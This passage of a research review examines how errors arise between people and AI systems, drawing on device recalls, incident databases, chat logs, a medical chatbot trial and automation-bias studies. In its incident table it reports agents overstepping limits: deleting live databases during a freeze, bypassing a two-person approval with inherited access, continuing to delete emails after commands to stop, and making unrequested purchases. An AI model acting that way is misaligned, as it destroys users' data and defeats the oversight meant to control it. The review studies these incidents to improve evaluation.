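A recall is a firmer outcome than a report because it is a formal action on a particular product. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled. They noted which standard problem codes appeared for each device, either in MAUDE or in safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries. Of the 31 devices with the code for usage problems, 12 had been recalled (39%), compared with 31 of the 872 devices without it (4%).

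Ren and colleagues then modelled the time from authorisation to recall, adjusting for the other problem codes and for characteristics such as whether the product included hardware. The hazard ratio for usage problems was 3.33, which means that among devices not yet recalled at any given time, those with usage problems had an estimated 3.33 times the recall rate of otherwise similar devices.

The 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, which means there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, a doubling of the hazard, or a tenfold increase. An increase is much more likely than a decrease, but its size is very uncertain. Ren and colleagues report an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. A reader who wants the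 95% interval to exclude 1 would call the result only suggestive.

The usage code records only whether anyone had reported such a problem by August 2024, not whether the report came before the recall. Since manufacturers issue safety notices to announce corrective actions, some notices that appear to predict a recall may have announced it.

Usage problems appeared for 12 recalled devices, software problems for 11 and problems with the device's output for 10. The article's summary states that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls", but the lead was one device, and a code on a recalled device does not show that the problem caused the recall. The coding scheme has a separate category for the human–device interface, which appeared for seven devices, four of them recalled. An interaction error could be coded as a usage, interface, labelling or output problem, depending on who described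 it.

### What a failure category records

Public databases of AI incidents cover a wider range of products, including agents that act for their users. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which summarise publicly reported cases and link to press coverage. They searched 3,754 records by product name, tag and title, then removed duplicates, which left 950 candidates. After reading the linked reports, they kept 695 incidents and excluded 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no failure between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

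They also checked what the search had missed, which few studies of this kind do. In a random sample of 280 records that the search had not returned, 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, a quarter of all the relevant ones. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the missed incidents matter more for the counts than for the list of categories.

Two researchers built the categories by describing in a few words what had broken down in each of 200 incidents, grouping similar descriptions, and revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. They ended with 12 failure modes in three stages: during the interaction, when something has gone wrong, and over time. They also coded autonomy as low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or observed. Autonomy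 was low in 453 incidents and high in 242. The table gives the count and one of Wang and colleagues' examples for each mode.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low | High | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | Chatbots on Meta's AI Studio claimed to be licensed therapists |
| During | Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | ChatGPT invented *Guardian* articles and attributed them to real reporters |
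| During | Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | An Alexa speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee |
| During | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze |
| During | Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | Lovable's agent reversed a login check, and more than 170 apps went out with the flaw |
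| When wrong | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | An OpenClaw agent went on deleting emails after repeated commands to stop |
| When wrong | No effective repair | 22 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent deleted a drive partition, bypassing the recycle bin |
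| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | Customers talked a Claude agent running a vending business into charging nothing |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a two-person sign-off |
| Over time | Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | A Tesla driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of 37 minutes on Autopilot before a fatal crash |

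The counts add up to 1,142 because the coders could give an incident more than one mode. This suits incidents such as the Cursor one, which involves too much access, too little time to intervene and no way to restore the backups. Recording only one of these would have hidden the other two.

Two people applying the same definitions may still disagree. To measure this, both researchers coded the same 139 incidents independently and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

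κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. If each of two coders assigned a label at random to 10% of incidents, they would agree on 82%, mostly because both left the label off. If they agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.72. Wang and colleagues reached kappas from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear role, and 0.95 for autonomy. The two coders who classified safety notices for Ren and colleagues reached 0.80. These are good figures, but high agreement shows only that the coders interpreted the definitions the same way. If a press report was wrong about an incident, all the coders could be wrong about it too.

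### What the configuration decides

Wang and colleagues' main conclusion is that what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends critically on its configuration, not only on the model. In the egg case, Operator would have returned a list of prices if it had been limited to reporting. In the nine-second deletion, the agent used an access token issued for managing internet domains that also allowed it to delete production data. A narrower token would have prevented any model from deleting the data. The owner of the inbox that OpenClaw was emptying could not stop the agent from a phone, and more than 200 emails were gone by the time the owner got to a computer to end the process.

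The Kiro incident shows that approval steps are not enough if an agent's permissions let it bypass them. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to a live system, but the agent was working with an engineer's elevated access and could skip that requirement. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

These cases make the conclusion convincing for particular incidents. It is less secure as a general finding, because Wang and colleagues inferred the effect of the configuration from accounts of single events and did not compare the same model on the same task under two configurations. They also acknowledge that most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so differences between the autonomy levels may come from newer products or from a shift in journalists' interests. All 12 modes occurred at both levels,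 partly because the researchers developed the modes from incidents at both levels, most of which were low-autonomy.

The modes also differ from the three-question test in that they describe the breakdown as people encountered it, whereas the test is about what would have prevented the outcome. The invented *Guardian* articles come under unclear provenance because readers could not tell where the text came from. Under the test, they were a component fault, because people may reasonably expect a model not to attribute invented articles to real reporters. They were an interaction error as well only if someone could realistically have built a version that looked up each article before displaying it.

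Other examples divide differently:

- An Asian student asked the image generator Playground AI to make a headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. This counts as a boundary violation in the taxonomy. It is plainly a fault in the model, and it is hard to think of an interface that would have prevented it, since a preview would only have displayed the same picture.
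- Replit's agent disobeyed an explicit instruction to change nothing, which is a component fault. Taking away its permission to write to the database during the freeze would have prevented the loss as well, so it is also an interaction error.
- The egg purchase was an interaction error, because requiring confirmation before any payment was a realistic change. Whether the agent was at fault depends on what OpenAI had specified about purchases.

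Not all 695 incidents can therefore be counted as interaction errors, and the paper gives no way to tell how many can. A coder would have to answer the three questions for each incident, and the records often lack the information needed. Neither database records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it had taken since the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could reverse the result. Wang and colleagues recommend that the databases add these fields and that evaluators examine the same points before release.

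### Failures that users do not signal

An incident enters a database only after somebody has noticed it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures that nobody had pointed out. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats without names. They found 29,640 failures among 168,563 English-language chats, or 18%. In 78% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, so a company that relied on complaints and corrections would have missed them.

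There were too many chats for people to read, so an AI model, Claude Sonnet, labelled them. It tagged each chat with any of 28 signals, such as the chatbot contradicting itself or the user correcting it, and gave the passage it based each tag on. The researchers tuned the model against 60 chats they had reviewed by hand. Each researcher then read 100 chats alongside the model's analysis and judged the tags to be high quality. However, reading the analysis together with the chat makes it easier to agree with the model. The model also could not ask users what their chats had been for.

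The count also depends on how strictly one defines a failure and on which model annotates the chats. The researchers tuned the annotator to leave out doubtful cases and counted only chats in which the answer did not do what the user asked. But the annotator rated 37% of the chats as less than good, including some that more or less served their purpose despite outdated code or invented citations. When two other models coded a random sample of 2,000 chats, Claude Opus 4.6 produced much the same mix of failures, while GPT-5.2 found many more failures with no other sign of trouble. The researchers think GPT-5.2 was worse at the tagging.

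The 78% figure also has to be interpreted carefully. Almost two thirds of the chats in the sample contained only one user message, which leaves no later message in which the user could complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at chats with several turns, the share of failures without an overt sign fell to about 55%. Users who stay silent may still have noticed the failure and corrected the text by hand, looked up a figure elsewhere or given up. Because the log is the same whether they did this or believed the answer, the figures do not measure automation bias.

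The share of failures that are visible also varies with the user's skill. For a companion paper, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a model rate how skilfully users dealt with the AI in about 27,000 chats. Three models tagged the same chats for signs of trouble, and one of them then decided whether there had been a failure, so the failure rates are not directly comparable with the 18% in the first paper. Among the least skilled users, 12% of failures were visible, compared with 59% among the most skilled. The skilled users also attempted harder tasks and had failures in more of their chats (64% against 24%). A company counting complaints could therefore conclude that its beginners were doing well. The contrast in visibility is partly built into the method, however, because the model judged skill from the same transcripts. A user who questions an answer appears more skilled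 for doing so, and also makes the failure visible.

The companion paper has a counterpart to the mammography machine in two sources that together made up 22% of its sample. A viral template for writing image prompts accounted for 4,335 chats, and what was probably an automated agent in a gaming group accounted for another 1,654. Nearly all the template chats were classified as coming from moderately skilled users and most of the agent chats as coming from the least skilled, so Potts and Sudhof left both groups out of their main results.

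### Unnoticed model errors and interaction errors

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight "archetypes". Two of them consist mainly of model errors that went unchallenged. In the *confidence trap*, the model presents something false or unsupported as certain, and in the *contradiction unravel*, it contradicts itself. One chat has both. A user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the model named Baltimore, then gave Baltimore 348 homicides and Chicago 492. This is a component fault by any reasonable expectation. A display that fetched the official table might also have prevented it, but the user's failure to protest does not alone make it an interaction error.

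Two kinds of error have to be judged case by case. In a *silent mismatch*, the model misunderstands the request, does something else without saying so, or gets a fact wrong. In a *drift*, it pursues a related goal instead of the user's. If the request was clear, the model was at fault. If the request left out something essential, a form that asked for it could have prevented the failure with the same model and user. In one chat, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for the first meeting of a group of colleagues. The model was at fault for exceeding the limit, because the request stated it. The model also wrote generic advice without asking about the subject or the pupils' age, which two boxes on a form would have supplied.

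The remaining archetypes are of little use for identifying causes. In a *walkaway* the user leaves, in a *death spiral* the conversation repeats itself, and in a *partial recovery* it gets partly back on course. A weak model, a vague request or a bad interface could cause any of these. A *mystery failure* is a chat in which the annotator found a failure but no other sign of trouble.

A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, examined 1,038 of the failures and judged that 91% involved "interactional dynamics". This is not the share of interaction errors, because the term included the failing model's own habits. The main one, which appeared in 79% of the failures, was writing an answer when it should have asked what the user meant. If users can reasonably expect a question, failing to ask one is a component fault.

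The same model also predicted that 94% of the failures would probably persist with a much more capable chatbot. This prediction comes from a single model that did not observe such chatbots, and Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that it is not established. They suggest testing it by coding chats with newer models in the same way.

Rerunning the failed requests with a newer model would be a more direct test and would help answer the first question, whether another model would have prevented the outcome. It would leave the third question open, because a better form might have prevented many of the same failures. A rerun also cannot show how the user would have replied to the new answer. The annotator was much more capable than the chatbots of 2023 but would be about as capable as the newer models, so it might overlook more of their mistakes.

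### Rules for coding

1. *Answer the three questions separately.* Allow several to be yes, and allow "cannot tell". Record a component fault only with the expectation that the model or person failed to meet. If a single cause is compulsory, the radiotherapy click becomes either a careless user or a bad screen.
2. *Describe first and categorise afterwards.* Write down what each party knew and could do, and who supplied the account. If the manufacturer is the only source for "use error", the coder should be able to see that later.
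3. *Measure agreement.* Have two people code the same random sample without consulting each other, and publish kappa for every category, since a good average can hide a category that nobody applies consistently. With AI annotators, people should check a random sample that includes chats the models passed as free of failure.
4. *Look for a dominant source.* Count products and users as well as reports, and give the results with and without the largest contributor.
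5. *Never read report counts as prevalence.* The expected number of reports is the number of uses, multiplied by the chance of failure, the chance that someone notices it and the chance that they then report it. Suppose two kinds of error have 50 reports each. If people notice and report one in ten of the first kind and one in a thousand of the second, there were about 500 errors of the first kind and 50,000 of the second.

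The second kind is likely to include many interaction errors, because a patient who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters will not report that the chatbot never asked about it. Researchers can use reports to establish that an error happens and in what configuration. To estimate how often it happens, they need a random sample of ordinary uses, including those that seemed to go well, and a way to check each result that doesn't depend on user complaints.

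## Comparing the model alone, the person alone and the two together

Unlike incident reports and chat logs, an experiment can show what would have happened if the person had not used the AI, or if the model had done the task without the person. To make these comparisons, researchers need to score the same tasks when done by people alone, by the model alone, and by people using the model.

### What each comparison shows

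Comparing people who have the AI with people who don't shows whether it helps them, and comparing the first group with the AI alone shows how much of the AI's ability is lost when people use it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses the term *human augmentation* when the pair does better than the person alone, and *human–AI synergy* only when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

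Two tasks that they describe show why an experimenter needs both comparisons. The tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and in each the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so it helped them, but they would have done better by accepting all its verdicts. People asked to identify birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is higher than either scored separately. Without the AI-alone score, an experimenter would have counted both tasks as successes.

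When a person and a model together do worse than the model alone, they have made interaction errors only if another realistic arrangement would have helped. With the hotel reviews, people could have accepted the AI's verdict unchanged. The model can't work alone for a patient with a headache, because somebody has to describe the headache to it first.

### A trial with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios

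Bean, Payne and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on medical chatbots in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being at home with a medical problem. One scenario described a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema with friends. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name all the medical conditions they considered relevant.

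Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the four doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the complete text of every scenario to each model 60 times, with no participant involved.

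| Relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| Listed by the user afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The average falls by about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's answer.

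The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.45 to 2.13. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The chatbot users did worse than both the models alone and the people without a chatbot, unlike in the hotel review task, where people with the AI at least did better than people without it.

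On the course of action, the models alone were correct in 56.3% of cases on average, and their users in fewer than 44.2%. The difference between each chatbot group and the control group was not statistically significant. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Summaries of the trial often fail to separate these two results. The abstract describes chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both measures, which understates how badly they did at naming conditions. Bean and colleagues write on their project page that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgment, but the trial supports this only for naming a condition, not for deciding whether to go to hospital.

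### What the transcripts explain

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out why the scores fell. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Missing information like this probably accounts for much of the 26-point drop, but 30 conversations are too few to say how much. The true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be from 36% to 70%.

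The models also made mistakes of their own. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended that a user in the UK call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In separate conversations, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent responses to similar messages. However, only the user who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such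 a bleed. The other user's omission contributed to the bad advice, but the model was also at fault, because a competent adviser should have been alarmed by the stiff neck or asked how the headache began.

The 34-point drop arose after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A typical user got one or two wrong suggestions for each right one and had no good way to tell them apart, so it would be unfair to say that users ignored good advice.

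The real loss at this stage was probably larger than 34 points, because users could name conditions that the model never mentioned. The control group's results show that many people can do this without a chatbot. If, for example, 5 of the 34.5 points came from users' own knowledge, only 29.5 came from the model's suggestions, and the loss was about 39 points.

The models' ranking also changed from stage to stage. Command R+ did worst when tested alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and its users then named the fewest relevant conditions. The margins of error overlap in the later stages, so some of this may be chance. Still, a hospital that chose among the three by how they scored without users would have had little reason to expect the best results with patients.

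### Why benchmarks and simulated users did not predict the results

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, compared each model's score with its users' results, and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Some of the question sets were very small, with only six questions on tinnitus, so the comparison could have missed a modest correlation, though hardly a gap of 60 points.

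Simulated patients did not reproduce the results of the real participants, even though a conversation with one seems closer to real use. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. They chose the right course of action in 57.3%, almost the same as the models alone. Their choices also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

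Simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hardest. To test this, the researchers fitted a line relating the simulated scores to the human ones. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but all their margins of error exclude 1.

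*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. This suggests that tests with simulated patients who behave the same way will miss much of the 26-point drop, because those patients volunteer facts that real patients leave out.

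*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulation underestimated the agent's performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from simulated scores would not correct them. The agent's success rate also changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users are still an inexpensive way to find faults and repeat a test exactly, but developers have to test an agent with people to find out how well it will work with them.

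### How much of the gap comes from the interaction

The 60-point difference between 94.9 and 34.5 does not measure interaction errors alone, because the model had an easier task when tested by itself. Doctors had already written down the relevant symptoms, and the model received every word. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) call the distance between a patient's vague complaint and a clinically usable description the *preformulation gap*. Doctors close it by taking a history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and the history alone in 66 of 80 new patients.

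A human doctor would also have done worse with half the symptoms than with the complete text. The 26-point drop therefore shows that the models did not obtain the missing facts, but not that a doctor would have obtained more of them. A group of participants who texted a doctor would have been a fairer comparison.

The scoring may also have widened the gap. It did not penalize wrong conditions, so listing more conditions could only improve the chance of being marked correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average. If a model working alone listed four or five, part of its advantage came from the length of its answer.

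The participants were also acting, which complicates the results. They had no pain or fear, and each received £2.25. Real patients have more reason to read the whole answer, and can say whether it hurts when they press on their stomach. But the participants had a clear description of their symptoms and could have copied all of it into the chat, whereas a real patient has to notice the symptoms first, possibly while feverish or frightened. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because its members were acting too, although acting might hinder a conversation more than a search.

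The share of errors that comes from the interaction also depends on the question being answered. The models alone almost always named a relevant condition, so nearly all the users' failures to name one arose during or after the conversation. But the models alone chose the wrong course of action in about 44% of cases, compared with roughly 57% for participants with a chatbot. Even if communication had been perfect, many people would still have received bad advice about where to go, and that decision matters more for a patient's safety than the name of the condition.

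Like the unmentioned stiff neck, many of the failures to name a condition were probably interaction errors, because a form that asked for the main symptoms first could have prevented them. The trial cannot confirm this, since every participant with a chatbot used the same plain chat window. Confirming it would require a trial that varies the interface and keeps the model the same.

### Whether newer models would do better

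Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. But greater medical knowledge could have raised users' scores on naming conditions only a little, because even perfect knowledge would have raised the models' own average by only 5 points. To raise users' scores much, a newer model would have to improve the conversation by asking for what the user left out and making the most likely explanation stand out. Better medical judgement could help a great deal with choosing a course of action, where the models alone were often wrong.

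One of the study's authors, a general practitioner, replied to the objection about old models in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*. According to this article, studies of newer systems for patient triage suggest that the same problems remain. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The available studies support part of that claim:

- University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* summarises a test of the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The testers used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. No members of the public took part, so this is evidence about the product's own judgement.
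- Hua and colleagues tested three models in July 2026 with scripted patients whose first messages were vague. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave advice on self-care before the patient had answered a single question. When a patient wrote about vomiting and suggested food poisoning, none of the models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medication. The patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin. There were only four cases, and each model went through each case once.

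These results make it likely that newer models still let important facts go unmentioned. They do not show what a real user would conclude from the answers, so they cannot show whether the 34-point drop has shrunk.

A larger trial in China is closer to a repeat. It aimed to enrol 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to the registration reproduced by Syfrah (2025), a website that lists clinical trials. Participants read one of 48 short cases, gave a diagnosis and a level of urgency without help, then answered again after using either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models. The researchers also tested models alone and 33 experienced doctors on the same cases. Recording each person's first answer is a useful addition because it separates what people already knew from what they learned from the chatbot. The registration, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

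*SymptomAI* (2026) avoids the problem of acting. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five AI agents. Agents that conducted a full interview about symptoms before offering a diagnosis did substantially better than agents that let the user guide the conversation. The comparison relied on participants' reports of what a clinician had diagnosed, and only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis. The study measured whether the agent's diagnosis was right, not whether the user understood it or acted on it. It therefore suggests a way to reduce the 26-point drop but provides no evidence about the 34-point drop.

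### What the pooled evidence adds

Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many experiments, of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second figure slightly overstates the disadvantage of working together, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be the one raised by chance.

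The average combines gains and losses. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain the results for the birds and the hotel reviews.

That pattern would be worrying if it still held, since AI now outperforms people at many more tasks. But most of these experiments predate the current kind of chatbot. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and about 85% of the results involved choosing among fixed options. For tasks such as writing or making images, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but too uncertain to rule out zero effect. The results also varied so much that the average is a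 poor guide to any particular system.

The evidence specific to language models in medicine is much thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified, but only two could be used to estimate diagnostic accuracy. In these two, clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74. That range includes both a severe fall in accuracy and an impossibly large improvement, so the estimate is of no use for planning. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always outperform it.

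Individual trials with doctors have had different results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors had the full text of each case, so no patient could leave anything out. This suggests that much of a model's advantage can be lost even when the user is an expert with all the facts.

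In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), by contrast, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. They also accepted some of its wrong answers, a problem that researchers can study more directly by planting errors in the advice. Because the two trials had different results, one can infer little from either alone about whether AI helps the people who use it.

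How people and AI combine their answers also seems to matter, so poor results from a pair don't depend only on the model and the people. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies, which found that clinicians benefited more when they considered the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first and saw the output afterwards. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found that groups combining diagnoses from doctors and language models were the most accurate.

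### Adding comparisons that locate the loss

The three basic scores show that something went wrong between the model and the person, but not where. A few additions to the experiment can narrow this down.

1. *Give the conversations to independent experts.* If doctors can identify the condition from what the user typed, the model had enough information and should have identified it too. If they cannot, someone needed to ask for more. The SymptomAI researchers did something similar when they gave clinicians the agents' conversations. The agents' diagnoses were more accurate than the clinicians', so poor use of the available information was probably not the agents' main weakness.
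2. *Give users an answer based on the full case.* This removes the effect of missing symptoms. If users still choose the wrong condition, the problem lies in how the answer presents it or in how they interpret it.
3. *Record an answer before the person sees the AI's.* The trial in China did this. Without it, a researcher cannot tell whether a right answer came from the model or from the user, or whether the model talked someone out of a right answer.

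Readers of a transcript can disagree even about what happened in it. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters independently assessed some of the longest conversations from the trial by Bean and colleagues. When a model failed to reply, one rater interpreted this as a technical problem and the other as hostility.

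## Testing whether people accept wrong advice

To find out whether people catch a model's mistakes or repeat them, researchers plant errors in its advice and record how people respond. A combined score for the person and the model does not show this. When people accept the wrong advice, researchers usually call it automation bias, a term from 1990s research on airline cockpits, such as *Automation Bias* by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues.

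People make an *error of commission* when they act on wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, for example by giving a wrong dose that a chatbot recommended. They make an *error of omission* when they miss a problem, such as a tumour, because the system did not flag it.

### The flight simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each completed eight short flights on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong or miss events, but the gauges and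 the map were always accurate.

The aid gave correct prompts for 88 of the 100 events, stayed silent on six and gave wrong instructions on six.

| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly without the aid | Handled correctly with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

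The 6.0 follows from the other figures because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not report, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events with correct prompts and about 6 fewer on the other 12. People can therefore show severe automation bias and still do better with the automation than without it.

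Professional pilots made similar errors in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking professionals how they would treat a system's advice is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

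### What is known about the causes

Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people tend to take shortcuts and that the computer makes this easier. People also put in less effort when they share a task, and they may treat the computer as a teammate or an authority.

The simulator experiment gives some support to the idea of shared responsibility. Students who thought the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered the question about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than what had led them to do it.

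If people are less careful when they share a task with a computer, adding a second person might help or might make them even less careful. Skitka tested this by comparing 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made no fewer errors of omission or commission. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which made the test somewhat harsh, but second checkers in hospitals and offices usually have other work too. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly either. Explaining the two kinds of error to them reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission.

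A good track record probably also leads people to accept wrong advice. The US health research agency AHRQ notes that people tend to monitor automation poorly when it is highly reliable. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions, the study does not show how many of the later errors those suggestions caused.

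The simulator experiment also does not show that excessive confidence in the aid was the main problem. On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. According to the report's table of correlations, students who estimated more failures made fewer errors, but the text beside the table interprets the correlation the opposite way. Even if the table is right, the reason may just be that attentive students noticed more of the aid's failures and so avoided following them.

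AHRQ also links automation bias to time pressure and high workload. This is plausible, since checking takes time, but the simulator experiment cannot confirm it because all the students had the same tasks. Students with the aid found the work as difficult as the others did and reported putting in as much effort, so their errors are hard to explain as laziness.

The right remedy depends on the cause of the error. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because it suggests that the user trusts the system too much and needs training. Training may do little for someone who missed a tumour because the software's marks drew attention to another part of the image.

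### Planting errors in a chatbot's advice

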